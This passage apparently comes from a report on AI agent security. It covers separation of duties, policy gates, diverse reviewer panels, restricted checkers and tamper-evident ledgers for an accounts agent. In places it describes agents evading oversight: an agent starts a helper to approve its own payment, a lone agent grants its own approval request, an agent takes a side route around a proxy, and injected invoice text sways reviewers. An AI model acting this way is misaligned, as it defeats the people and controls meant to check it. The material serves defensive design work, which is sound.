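The alternative is a stable role, a fixed set of permissions that goes with a job, such as paying registered suppliers up to $5,000 each. Its great advantage is that people can examine it. If a company has a dozen roles, an auditor can read all of them before the system starts. If the accounts agent handles 60 invoices a day and each gets its own grant, a 250-day working year produces 15,000 grants, and nobody will read them all. Roles also cause fewer interruptions, and they don't require a service that constantly creates permissions and that attackers could take over.

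Task grants limit losses better than the role does when the agent has been misled. A dishonest supplier who manipulates the agent could collect $5,000 several times under the role before anyone noticed, but could collect only the sums for which grants are open under task grants. A grant also expires with its task, whereas people tend to leave a role in place because cancelling it would interrupt everyone who relies on it.

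The protection a task grant provides depends on who writes it. If the agent's own request determines the grant, a manipulated agent will ask for what the attacker wants and receive short-lived permission to do it. If a person has to write 60 grants a day, that is enough for them to start approving requests automatically. For payments, the strongest arrangement is probably to have ordinary software create the grant from a purchase order that the agent cannot edit, so that the amount and payee come from a record that existed before the invoice arrived. This arrangement doesn't work for the many tasks that have no such record.

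The two approaches can work together. In Muruaga's design, an agent's role sets the most authority it can have, and the session can only reduce it. A company can then decide how much to reduce it for each type of action. Narrow grants are worth the trouble for payments and outgoing email, which are difficult or impossible to undo. The role alone is probably enough for looking up a due date.

Muruaga also has the user declare a session's purpose, including the files and types of action it may involve, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. The clerk may not be able to list every supplier at that stage, but can easily exclude the legal bills. Muruaga's gateway checks such exclusions first, and they override every permission.

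## How can duties be divided so that no component both proposes and approves?

A narrow credential limits what a component can do, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the component's decisions. If the agent that proposes a payment can also approve it, a misled agent will approve its own mistake. Accountants addressed this problem long before computers by assigning the steps of a transaction to different people. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and someone else has a chance to notice an honest error. Software components can divide their work the same way, as long as they really are separate, which is harder to ensure with agents than with clerks.

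### From accounting to computer security

An accounts employee who can register suppliers, enter invoices and release payments could invent a supplier, enter an invoice from it and pay the money into a private account. The books would balance, and the employee would have used only rights that the company granted. If a different employee handled each step, the same fraud would require three people to collude.

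David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney brought this practice into computer security with *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military security policies mostly concerned secrecy. Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses care more about whether their data are correct, according to *Commercial Security*, a textbook page from the University of Cambridge. In their model, people change important data only through approved programs, and no one may carry out a sensitive sequence of operations alone. Two professional societies and two American government bodies held a workshop in response that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

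Staff can also check commercial records against physical evidence by counting the stock in the warehouse and comparing the money the company holds with its ledgers. For vendor A's invoice, they could check that the goods arrived and that the bank statement shows one payment of $4,200. Such checks can expose an error that everyone in the chain accepted because they all worked from the same false record.

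### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, nobody may hold two conflicting roles. A clerk who enters invoices can never release payments, even for invoices someone else entered. The system can enforce this when an administrator assigns roles, and an auditor can check it by reading the list of role assignments. A small office may find it too rigid, because payments stop whenever the only person who can release them is away.

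Dynamic separation allows one person to hold both roles but not to use both on the same case. For example, a clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue cheques, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared. This needs fewer people than giving the two roles to different people, but it also needs a reliable history of each case, because the system must check who prepared a voucher before deciding who may issue the cheque.

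Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation of duties very difficult to achieve. Nash and Poland disagreed and described a dynamic policy from real business that a system could enforce efficiently, though not with only the mechanisms in the US government's evaluation criteria of the time. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It applied a sensible policy that included separation of duties, yet it met neither the government's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

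A small test by Yu and colleagues shows dynamic separation in a system built around an agent. Their prototype checks proposed share trades against an investment fund's rules, and a trade that breaks the rules needs an override. The prototype refused to let a portfolio manager approve such a trade without the right to override. It also refused a user who had that right, because the same user had submitted the trade. A compliance officer could then approve it. The prototype only recorded the trades it cleared, so no money was at stake, but an accounts department would want the same check for payments.

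### Counting the parties

Separating two roles does not always ensure that enough people take part in a task. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri state the aim of static separation in terms of a minimum number of users, k, chosen for each task. No group of fewer than k users may together hold every permission that the task needs.

In our example, paying a new supplier takes four permissions: registering the bank details, proposing the payment, approving it and releasing the money. Companies usually enforce separation with mutually exclusive roles, which one person may not hold together. The value of k depends on which roles exclude each other.

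| Rule about roles | Fewest parties who could make a payment by themselves |
|---|---|
| No exclusions | One, holding all four permissions |
| Nobody may both propose and approve | Two: one registers and proposes, the other approves and releases |
| Nobody may hold more than one of propose, approve and release | Three, one of whom also registers |
| Nobody may hold more than one of the four | Four |

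The familiar ban on approving one's own request thus guarantees only two parties. A company that wants three has to exclude more combinations, and it should decide on the number before it writes the exclusions. (In a large system, checking that the exclusions achieve the number is a hard computation.)

The count also has to include the authority to assign roles. An administrator with that authority may hold none of the four permissions now but could take all of them at any time. For that administrator, k is one regardless of the table of roles, unless role changes also require a second person.

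### Planner, policy gate, executor and auditor

Jing applies the accounting principle to agents that run commands and change files. The design, called the Three-Department Governance Architecture, is named after a system of government in imperial China in which one department drafted decisions, a second reviewed them and a third carried them out. Jing adds an auditor, and calls the policy engine the policy gate.

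Suppose the accounts agent needs to run a script that moves last year's paid invoices into an archive. The work passes through the four roles as follows.

1. The planner drafts the action. It can send the policy gate a command in ordinary text, or a structured form that gives an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and values of specified types. With the form, the gate does not have to interpret the many ways of writing the same command.
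2. The policy gate applies its rules and returns "allow", "ask" or "deny". It also binds any approval to the script's exact contents. "Ask" means that a person must approve on the spot. If nobody replies in time, the system records a refusal and attributes it to no individual.
3. The executor has the privileges to run the script. After the usual request-binding checks, it records for itself that it has used the approval, so that a fault in another service cannot leave the approval open for a second run.
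4. The auditor reads the ledger on a schedule. Each action should have a decision, an execution, a receipt and a closing entry, and the auditor reports whatever remains unresolved. It does not decide whether an action runs.

The planner can't approve the script, the gate can't run it, and the executor can't run anything that hasn't been approved. The gate applies fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation from the agent has no effect on it, but a person who answers an "ask" can be persuaded. Jing makes this point about a similar case, in which a human decides whether to grant a model more access than its restricted environment allows.

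An "ask" verdict also gives no protection if no independent person is available to answer it. In the headline results, Jing cautiously assumes that a lone agent would grant its own request and counts every "ask" as an action that ran, which reduces the three verdicts to two. The same thing happens when a company lets the agent's own account answer approval requests, perhaps to keep work moving overnight.

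The four roles don't cover the authority to write the rules or to override a "deny". Jing also ran the experiments on a single computer, where anyone with full administrator rights could alter the gate, the executor and the ledger. In that setup, the roles divide the agent's authority but not the administrator's. The division also doesn't explain all of the protection that Jing measured, since much of the final gain came from the operating system's restrictions on the agent.

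### Policy author, enforcer and audit verifier

Jing's roles divide the handling of a single action. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) instead separates writing the rules, enforcing them, and verifying afterwards that the system followed them. The design relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer's memory that the hardware encrypts so that other programs, even privileged ones, should be unable to read or alter what runs there.

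The people and automated pipelines in the policy author role write, sign and publish the rules from outside the enclave. The signing keys stay in separate hardware or a key management service and never enter the enclave.

The enforcer runs inside, where it checks the signature on each rule, combines new rules with existing ones and compiles them into a map of the outputs the model may produce. A language model scores every possible next token and then chooses one. Before the model chooses, the enforcer sets the score of each forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Sharma's example is an agent that recommends doses of vincristine, a cancer drug, after a regulator cuts the limit from 1.5 to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Once the new rule takes effect, the agent cannot write a dose above 0.75, but it can still recommend a dose within the limit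 that is wrong for the patient.

The audit verifier is again outside the enclave. The enclave issues a signed record of each decision, and independent systems check and report on these records.

This arrangement protects the rules well because an attacker inside the enclave has no signing key and so cannot publish a false rule to other machines. Sharma goes further and says that a breach of the enforcer would make the system refuse every action, with no fraudulent rules or suppressed records. But in the next paragraph, Sharma concedes that an attacker who can run code in the enclave would control both how rules are combined and how tokens are filtered. That attacker could stop applying the genuine rules without needing a false one.

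The records have a similar weakness. If the attacker can use the enclave's record-signing key, a false record will carry a valid signature, as the malicious LiteLLM release did in October. The external verifier can detect later changes to a record, but to detect one that was false when the enclave signed it, the verifier needs another source for comparison, such as the hospital's own dispensing log.

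Another gap is that the same role, the author, writes, signs and publishes each rule, and the division doesn't require a second party to approve it. If an automated pipeline publishes a dose limit with the decimal point in the wrong place, the enforcer will apply the limit as written. A company would have to split the author's role as well, for instance by requiring a pharmacist to sign what a programmer wrote.

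Sharma tested the logic by having a program explore a simplified model of the system with one agent and three possible actions. The program reached 324 distinct states and found none in which a forbidden action went through. The design assumes that the enclave's hardware is intact, so the result does not cover a breach. Sharma's speed figures are targets, not measurements of a running system.

### Separation in name only

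Four components that look separate in a diagram may in practice act as one, so a single attack or mistake could get past all of them. This happens easily among agents because an agent, unlike a human clerk, can often start another agent in seconds. An industry analysis that Jing quotes warns that agents can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

Suppose the accounts agent is not allowed to approve its own payments. It starts a helper, gives it the reviewer's role and supplies a summary of the doctored invoice. The helper finds the summary in order and approves the payment. The ledger shows two names, so the payment passes a dynamic rule that compares the proposer's name with the approver's, even though both decisions came from the same task and the same text.

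To prevent this, the company could treat all agents that descend from one task as a single party. The system would then need a record of who started each agent, which delegation tokens are meant to preserve. It would also have to choose the reviewer and keep the proposing agent from writing the reviewer's instructions. Jing's experiments do not cover this problem because they leave out collusion among several agents.

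Shared administration has the same effect. The policy engine, approval service and executor may each have their own account, but if one cloud administrator can reset all three passwords, an attacker needs only that administrator's login. LiteLLM's two-engineer rule failed in a similar way. A more accurate value of k is the smallest number of people, machines or accounts that an attacker would need to control, including those that can create or recover the others.

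Even reviewers with different owners, accounts and machines can make the same mistakes if they reason alike. When the reviewers are language models, this may be the most common reason separation exists in name only, because the easiest way to get several reviewers is to run several copies of one model.

### How much three reviewers help

Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of bad requests, and any one of them can block a request. A bad request gets through only if all three miss it. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. Of 10,000 bad requests, one reviewer would let through about 1,000, and all three together about ten.

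Now suppose that 5% of bad requests fool all three reviewers for a common reason, such as a style of forged invoice that their shared model doesn't recognise. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall. Half of those misses come from the common weakness, and the rest come from the other 95% of requests, where each reviewer misses 5 in 95, or about 5.3%. The probability that all three miss one of these by chance is about 0.00015. The share of bad requests that all three miss is therefore 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00015, or about 5.01%.

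The three reviewers therefore let through about 501 of the 10,000 bad requests. That is about half as many as one reviewer would let through, and 50 times as many as predicted by assuming their errors are independent. Adding more copies makes almost no difference, because the 500 requests that exploit the common weakness get past every copy. Each reviewer would still show the promised 90% accuracy, so the company could discover the problem only by checking whether the reviewers fail on the same requests.

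More reviewers also block more good requests. If any one of three reviewers can block a request, and each independently blocks 2% of good ones by mistake, together they block 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%.

### Reviewers that differ

In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) propose a way to make reviewers less likely to fail together. They test it on changes that agents might make to cloud systems. An agent submits a proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards and the evidence it gathered. The system estimates how much harm the change could do and selects two, four or seven reviewers accordingly. The reviewers must come from a mix of model families and have different assignments, such as security auditor or database administrator. The system also excludes pairs of reviewers whose past errors coincide too often.

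Each reviewer votes and receives a confidence score, which the system calibrates against past performance. The change passes only if

Σ wᵢcᵢ ≥ τ,

where the sum covers the reviewers who approve, w is a reviewer's weight, c is its confidence and τ is a threshold that rises with the possible harm. For example, three approving reviewers might have weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 and confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Their total is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.6, which passes a threshold of 2.5. If the last reviewer's confidence fell to 0.4, the total would be 2.3 and the change would fail. Reviewers in certain critical roles can also veto a change outright if they are confident enough.

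The reviewers can only read and vote. Before a separate gate carries out the change, it independently determines which reviewers the system should have selected. This prevents a corrupt intermediary service from collecting votes from a panel more likely to approve the change.

He and Yu wrote 500 artificial scenarios, such as deleting old backups to free space when one of them is the only usable copy. They used 100 to set the weights and estimate how often reviewers fail together. The main comparison covers 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios from the other 400, each run five times.

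| Who reviews the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules alone | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full design | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Several copies of one model did no better at stopping unsafe changes than an agent reviewing its own work. The gap between 18.5% and 21.0% is small enough to be chance. The arithmetic on shared weaknesses predicts this result.

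The fall from 21.0% to 0.3% probably overstates the value of variety. The identical reviewers were all copies of a compact model, whereas the full design could also use larger ones, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers. In a fairer comparison, He and Yu switched off only the diversity requirement, and unsafe approvals rose to 6.9%. Removing the vetoes instead raised them to 3.7%. When every reviewer had the same general assignment, the system approved 14.8% of unsafe changes and refused 15.1% of safe ones. He and Yu call these comparisons preliminary, but the results suggest that telling reviewers to look for different things matters at least as much as using different models.

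The design depends on knowing which reviewers make the same mistakes, and that is hard to learn from a small sample. Only 30 of the 100 scenarios used for the estimates were unsafe. A reviewer that misses 10% of unsafe changes would miss about three of those, too few to estimate how often two reviewers miss the same one. When He and Yu simulated stronger links between reviewers by resampling their votes, unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 8.4% with full correlation. The remedies were tested on invented scenarios that He and Yu labelled themselves, so nobody can yet say how they would perform on a real company's changes.

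Different models can also be wrong for the same reason if they all read the same evidence. If the gateway gives three reviewers an invoice with the thief's account number on it, they may all approve the payment because it matches the invoice. Instructions hidden in the evidence can also influence the reviewers directly, as He and Yu acknowledge. At least one reviewer should therefore have another source of facts, such as a supplier register that the gateway cannot edit.

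Another way to add variety is to combine a model with fixed rules. Jing notes that the two fail in different cases. Rules can miss a dangerous command written in an unusual form, even if a model would recognise its meaning. A model may accept a request merely because it sounds authorised, which makes no difference to fixed rules. Jing leaves the combination for future work.

### One enforcer or several

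There is also a serious case for concentrating enforcement in one place, despite the arguments so far for dividing authority. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a single proxy between agents and all their tool servers, which accept connections only from the proxy. An agent that discovers a server's address still cannot connect to it directly, which closes the kind of side route that the agents in Kodathala's test took. Because every call passes through the proxy, one log can cover them all.

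The proxy is also meant to be easy to check. It enforces mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may do, for whom and until when. A mandate can require a value to equal something, appear on a list, fall within a range, begin with certain characters, or be present or absent. It can also cap a total, such as the sum of all payments. Racioppi left out anything resembling a general programming language so that the reason for each decision fits on one line. A finance manager could read "pay registered suppliers, up to $5,000, ask me first" and know what the proxy will do. Anderson wanted a check small enough to analyse, and several enforcers with their own rule languages would be harder to analyse than one proxy.

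The drawback is that the design depends heavily on the proxy. An attacker who took over the proxy would control the only identity that every tool server accepts. If the proxy failed, every agent would stop, as the websites behind Cloudflare's proxy did. Racioppi also says that the design can detect but not prevent tampering by the proxy's operator, who could suppress recent records before an outside service timestamps them. A company may also need more than one proxy. If an agent works through two proxies that each allow it to spend $5,000, it can spend $10,000 unless they track its spending jointly. Racioppi lists conflicts between such limits as an open problem. The system was still being built when Racioppi described it, and the work includes a plan for measuring delay and completeness but no results.

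Sharma's enclave similarly concentrates duties in one process, although the design looks divided from outside. That process checks signatures, combines rules, tracks their order, compiles them and filters the model's tokens. Sharma mentions StackWarp, a flaw in several generations of AMD processors that can break the protection of this type of enclave, and accepts that an attacker who used it could take over several of these functions together. Sharma's proposed safeguards include keeping the program small and storing the policy keys elsewhere. Sharma leaves to future work the option of splitting the functions among smaller enclaves.

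Dividing the work also has drawbacks. In the prototype that Yu and colleagues built, answering one question about the carbon emissions of four companies took 27 exchanges between components, which they cite as a sign that physical separation adds interfaces, delay and ways to fail. But that total counts each request and each reply, and eight of the 27 only fetched a figure for each company. A single program would have had to do much of the same work internally. Yu and colleagues did not build an undivided version for comparison, so the overhead that separation adds remains unknown.

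Dividing duties among more services makes failures more likely. Suppose a payment needs four services and each works 99.9% of the time. If one such service did everything, payments would be unavailable for about nine hours a year. With four services that fail independently, all four are working 99.6% of the time, and payments are unavailable for about 35 hours a year. Every extra interface also needs its own check that messages are genuine and complete, and a programmer can get any of these checks wrong.

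Yu and colleagues recommend physically separating components that need different credentials, levels of trust, capacity or update schedules. Otherwise, they would allow components to share a machine, as long as it remains clear which one owns each decision.

A division limits harm when an attacker needs both parts, and can increase it when either part is enough, as with the two servers of SecureClaw's optional policy engine. If a separate executor verifies approvals, a hostile policy engine still needs somebody to submit a request. Splitting Sharma's enclave into a rule compiler and a token filter may achieve much less, because an attacker who controls either one could let a forbidden action through. The compiler can produce rules that permit everything, and the filter can ignore the rules. The smaller enclaves would help if each were much harder to attack than the present one, or if one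 could check the other's output.

This favours sending all supplier payments to the bank by a single route, through one small policy engine. The company can keep the rule checks together in that engine, since splitting them would mainly create more places to attack. Different parties should control the writing of rules, the bank credentials and the ledger, because a party that controlled all three could pay itself and erase the evidence.

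## How is the authority of checkers and record-keepers limited?

The policy engine, the reviewers and the auditor hold no bank credentials, so none of them can pay anyone. But judging a payment to vendor A requires knowing the payee, the amount and the rules, and auditing a year of payments requires reading about all of them. Designers therefore try to give these components broad access to information but very little power to act.

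### A checker that can only refuse

The simplest restriction lets a checker refuse an action but not start or change one. If the executor pays only when both the policy engine and a second checker approve the payment, adding the second checker cannot cause a payment that the policy engine would have blocked.

Refusing is still a form of authority, because a faulty or hostile checker could hold up vendor A's payment until after Friday, or block every supplier except one. If it explains its refusals in free text, it can also steer the agent, which will read the explanation and adjust its next proposal. Fixed reason codes leave much less room for steering.

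A checker should also be unable to change the rules it applies. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose an operating-system layer that controls what an agent can read, remember and do. They point out that if a rule in an ordinary policy engine is too generous, the engine grants the excess access, and no other part of the system can detect the mistake because the policy is the authority on what is allowed. They therefore use a chain of signed limits, in which the developer, the operator and the running system can each narrow, but not widen, the limit signed at the previous stage.

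Suppose the company signs a limit of $5,000 for each supplier payment, and the policy author later types $50,000 by mistake. The policy engine approves a payment of $8,000, but the executor checks the signed limit and refuses. This works only if the executor checks the limit itself and the policy engine can't access the signing key. The signed file also needs a version number or an expiry date. Otherwise an attacker could reuse an older, higher limit whose signature is still valid.

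### The action checker in Chrome

Google uses a restricted checker in its Chrome browser, where an agent can visit websites and do tasks such as filling a shopping basket. A planning model reads the pages and chooses each step, so a malicious page can influence it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that examines each proposed step before the browser carries it out.

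The critic checks whether the proposed action serves the user's stated goal. It sees only metadata about the action, never the unfiltered web page, and it can only approve or reject. After a rejection, it sends feedback to the planner, which tries another plan and can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing. Eight months later, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) describes the same arrangement as part of Chrome's auto browse feature.

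Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic "directly". If the metadata include any text that the planner wrote, a page could still reach the critic through the planner. The critic's narrow view also limits what it can catch. In the accounts department, such a checker would see a request to deal with new invoices and a proposal to pay one of them, so it would have no reason to object to the thief's account number.

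Chrome therefore uses other checks alongside the critic. A gating function, also kept away from web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. In the full design, it keeps one list of sites the agent may read and another of sites where the agent may also click and type, though Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the second list. A fixed rule restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, since a made-up address could carry private data to an attacker. Another model reads every page the agent sees, looking for injected instructions, and can stop actions that result from them. This model is more exposed to manipulation than the critic, but it can notice things the critic never sees.

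Google tests these defences with automated attacks and offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who break them. Neither account includes how often the critic wrongly approves or rejects a step, so the two show that Google uses the design but not how well it works.

### A small privileged part inside one program

A checker is a program, and a flaw anywhere in it may expose everything it holds. Programmers can reduce this risk by dividing the program into separate parts, a method called privilege separation. The best-known example is OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote machines.

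The OpenSSH server needs root, the account with full control of a machine, for some of its work. It must also interpret data from strangers who have not logged in. When one process did both, a bug in the code that interpreted the data could give a stranger root access. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes a version that runs the two jobs with different rights.

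1. The server starts two processes. A large one handles all the data from the network, and a small one, the monitor, keeps root.
2. Until the user has logged in, the large process runs under an account with few rights and can see only an empty directory, according to OpenSSH's own notes, hosted by DragonFly BSD.
3. When the large process needs something done as root, it asks the monitor. The monitor understands a much smaller set of messages than the full network protocol, so its programmers have fewer chances to make a mistake.
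4. The monitor decides whether the login succeeded, as Provos, in *Separating OpenSSH's Privileges For Safety*, explained when he announced the project. An attacker who controls the large process cannot simply declare that the password was right.

Provos and colleagues report that the division would have prevented known security flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH, including some that nobody had discovered when they built it. This is better evidence than exists for most designs in this field, because the researchers could not have tailored the division to flaws they did not know about.

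Developers have had to maintain the boundary ever since. Engineers at Sun Microsystems accepted the idea but disagreed with the design, according to notes kept by illumos. OpenSSH 10.0, released in 2025, moved the login code into a separate program, so that it no longer shares memory with the code that runs the rest of the connection (OpenSSH, *Call for testing*). In July 2026 the developers added stricter checks on the data passed between the separated parts, according to release notes carried by Openwall (2026).

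A policy engine could be divided in the same way. A large process with no privileges would read the request and turn it into a few typed fields, such as payee, amount and date. A small process would hold the key that signs approvals, and it would have to apply the rules to those fields itself. If it signed whatever verdict the large process sent, an attacker who took over the large process could approve anything.

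### Facts that the agent cannot see

Chrome's critic is safer because it has access to little information, but some decisions require facts that appear neither in the user's request nor in the proposed action. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three harmless-looking files, including a document on staffing and pay that the human resources department left there temporarily. Only human resources and managers may see that document. No one has attacked the agent, but it shares all three files because nothing it can read shows that one is restricted.

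Wu and Gong built a test from 120 cases of this kind, 60 in which the obvious action breaks a company rule and 60 similar cases in which it does not. The agents' tools returned ordinary business data without labels such as "confidential". Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ran every case, and people reviewed all 600 runs. The agents broke the rule in 286 of the 300 runs (95.3%) where the obvious action would break it.

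Giving the models the company's general rules, but not the facts about particular files and people, reduced this to 122 of 300 (40.7%). The rate ranged from 25% to 85% across models. The instructions also told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, and Wu and Gong accept that this probably raised the number of violations.

They then applied two checkers to the original runs. The reviewers had found 304 violations in those runs, including some in cases meant to be safe. One checker searched the visible text for warning signs such as sums of money and words like "salary". The other, Sentinel, also had a map of the company's people, documents and projects, with labels showing who was allowed to receive what.

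| Checker | Violations caught, of 304 | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text only | 122 | 5 | 68.8% |
| Sentinel, with company facts | 267 | 5 | 93.0% |

Sentinel treats each action as a proposed change to the map. It makes the change on a temporary copy, tests the result against seven rules, and allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification. It also records what the agent has read. If an agent reads an internal financial report and later tries to email an outside partner, Sentinel adds a link from the report to the partner, finds that the report's label forbids that link, and blocks the email.

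Using the company facts more than doubled the number of violations caught, with no increase in false alarms. The comparison favors Sentinel, because Wu and Gong wrote both the cases and the rules, and the map contained every relevant fact. They say the text checker, a set of simple patterns, does not represent commercial products. In a further test, Sentinel caught every violation with the complete map. When Wu and Gong removed people and documents from the map at random, it caught 86.8% of violations on average with 90% of the entries left and 51.6% with half of them left. A real company's records will have gaps, and some will be out of date.

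The facts a checker needs to do its job also make it worth attacking. To stop the accounts agent from sending legal bills to vendor A, the checker's map has to record that the bills exist, how sensitive they are and who may read them. Someone who stole the map would learn which files to steal next, even if it contained none of their contents.

Labels reveal less than documents, so a checker should hold labels instead of documents where labels are enough. Some rules need more than labels. For example, one of Sentinel's rules needs the actual figures from confidential files because it searches outgoing emails for dollar amounts and percentages that appear in them. The checker could instead query other systems for one fact at a time and keep no map. But it would then need permission to query all of those systems, which is how Kyverno became a confused deputy, and it could not decide anything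 while one of them was down.

Refusals also reveal information. Sentinel's explanation for blocking the email names the report, its label and the recipient. Even without an explanation, an agent could propose a harmless email to each of 30 contacts and learn from the refusals which ones have left the company. Limiting the number of refused proposals in a session would slow this, and a sudden run of refusals should trigger an alert.

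Chrome's and Sentinel's approaches are compatible because they concern different information. Chrome withholds text from the critic if an attacker may have written it, whereas Sentinel adds the company's own records. A checker can use those records without seeing an attacker's text if they arrive as fixed labels. A document's title would be unsafe to include because an outside supplier may have written it.

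### When the checker is a language model

Anderson wanted a check small enough to analyse completely, which nobody can do with a language model. Designers use models as checkers anyway, because no one can write a fixed rule for deciding whether a step on a shopping site serves the user's request.

In AgentKernel, one language model examines incoming content for attempts to manipulate the agent, and another judges whether a proposed action fits the user's goal. In their discussion of limitations, Zou and colleagues place both inside the trusted computing base and write that the models' resistance to attack is "not yet characterized for agent-security workloads". They add that the surrounding layers reduce the risk of one model's failure spreading but do not eliminate it. Yet the formal list of trusted components earlier in the paper omits both models, so a reader relying on it would wrongly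 conclude that the guarantees depend on no language model.

AgentKernel first applies fixed rules to an action and consults the second model only if the rules cannot settle it. Zou and colleagues argue that the model's mistakes therefore do not degrade security, which is true for actions the rules refuse outright. But when the rules pass an action to the model, the model's approval may be what allows it to run. The remaining protection then comes from restrictions on which files and network addresses the tool can reach.

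Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 harmful proposals, of which the rules refuse 900 and send 100 to the model. If the model wrongly approves one in ten, ten of them run. If the attacker finds wording that always persuades the model, all 100 run, but the rules still block the other 900. A model that could only refuse proposals that the rules had approved would be safer still, because fooling it would leave the company no worse off than having no model. But the rules would then have to decide the difficult cases, and the company would have to accept more false denials or more harmful approvals.

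### Failing open, failing closed and emergency overrides

Checkers can crash, lose their connections or receive files they cannot read. A system fails open if actions then go ahead unchecked, and fails closed if they stop. The two versions of Cloudflare's proxy showed that both choices can cause problems.

Suppose the policy engine is down for a day, a delayed payment costs the company $20 in late fees, and a fraudulent one costs $4,200. Failing open, which lets payments through unchecked, is cheaper only if fewer than about one proposed payment in 211 is fraudulent. That might well be true on an ordinary day, but an attacker who can crash the engine will send forged invoices while it is down, raising the fraud rate. Failing closed is the better choice for payments and outgoing email, which the company may be unable to undo. Looking up a due date could reasonably fail open.

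An attacker can also exploit a checker that fails closed, by crashing it to stop the company's work. The resulting delay is usually less harmful than a theft, but not for a hospital system that an agent helps to run.

A checker can fail partially when it works but lacks a fact. In Wu and Gong's logic, a rule without the facts it needs returns neither a pass nor a fail, and the checker asks for clarification. The person it asks may not know the answer either. For example, the user who wanted to share the onboarding folder did not know that one of the files was restricted.

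A system built to fail closed does not always do so. Jing tested 32 deliberately broken situations, such as a missing policy file or a ledger that could not accept entries, and the system failed closed in 28 of them (87.5%). The measured rate once fell to 81.2%, although the system had not become worse, because a code change had stopped some of the simulated faults from taking effect without alerting anyone.

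Failing closed can also hide defects. In Jing's system, a programming error crashed the policy gate on two kinds of request, and the gate turned each crash into a refusal, which made the system stricter than intended. Counting refusals caused by errors separately from refusals under a rule would expose such errors.

If a system fails closed, somebody eventually needs a way past it. In Jing's design, a denied action can proceed only with an explicit override. Many organisations keep an emergency account, often called a break-glass account, that works even when the normal login or approval service is down. The finance department might use one to pay wages while the policy engine is being repaired.

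Such an account has most of the authority that the rest of the architecture tries to divide. Companies can limit the danger by splitting the password between two people, capping what the account can spend and having it expire after a few hours. Each use should alert people who cannot use the account, and be recorded somewhere the account cannot access. The agent must have no access to the account, since an attacker could inject an instruction that presents anything as an emergency. Staff also need to practice using the account, because if it fails during an outage, they will be tempted to improvise a less controlled override.

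### Why an unaltered ledger can be incomplete

Other services should only be able to add to the ledger, and the auditor should only be able to read it. An attacker who takes over a read-only auditor can't approve payments or erase records of them, but can still leave things out of the auditor's reports and read everything in the ledger. This is another reason to keep sensitive contents out of the ledger.

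A hash chain makes later changes visible. Each entry in the ledger gets a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

dₙ = H(dₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where rₙ is the new record, dₙ₋₁ the previous fingerprint and H a hash function, which computes a fingerprint as HMAC does but without a secret key. Suppose entry 40 records the payment of $4,200 to vendor A, and somebody changes it to $2,400. Its fingerprint changes, so entry 41 no longer matches, and neither does anything after it.

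Someone with full control of the ledger can recompute every fingerprint from entry 40 onwards and produce a new chain with no visible break. To detect this, the company can send the latest fingerprint each hour to a separate custodian, such as an outside auditor, whose systems the ledger's administrators cannot change. If someone rewrites the chain, its fingerprint for that point will no longer match the custodian's copy. An administrator could still rewrite or remove entries added since the last copy undetected, which may be up to an hour of records.

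Neither measure helps detect a payment that never reached the ledger. If the payment that should have been entry 40 is never recorded, the next record becomes entry 40 and links correctly to entry 39, so the chain is intact and matches the custodian's copy.

Jing found that a ledger can lose records even without an attacker. The ledger was complete when actions ran one after another, but when several programs wrote to it at the same moment, they interfered with one another and records disappeared.

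| Programs writing at once | Records lost before the fix | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | None |
| 4 | 21.93% | None |
| 8 | 31.32% | None |

The tests also left 12 damaged lines in the ledger. Programs that read the ledger skipped such lines without reporting them, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them. The fix made each program lock the file, write its whole record in one operation and wait until the record was on disk. Each write then took about 4.5 times as long. Jing repeated the test five times at each level on a single computer, which is good evidence that the fix works on one machine but little evidence that it would work for a ledger spread over several.

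Losses on the earlier scale would have severely impaired the auditor, which looks for actions missing at least one of their four entries. If each entry had an independent 9.66% chance of being lost, about a third of all actions would be missing at least one. At a 31.32% chance, more than three-quarters would be. Nobody could investigate that many, so a real irregularity would be easy to overlook. At the higher rate, about 1% of actions would lose all four entries and leave no trace.

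A complete ledger can itself cause delays if the executor has to search it before acting, for instance to confirm that an approval is unused. In Jing's first version, finding the oldest record among 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, and a busy installation could reach that size in a month or two. Reading from the newest end cut the search for a recent approval from about 164 milliseconds to less than one, but finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds. An attacker could slow the system by repeatedly presenting very old approvals.

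The auditor can again use the bank statement to find missing records. Zou and colleagues would also compare the record of what ran with the agent's stated plan. This can reveal a step the agent claims to have taken but didn't, but it may miss a payment that a misled agent left out of its plan.

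## How is excess authority found before a system runs?

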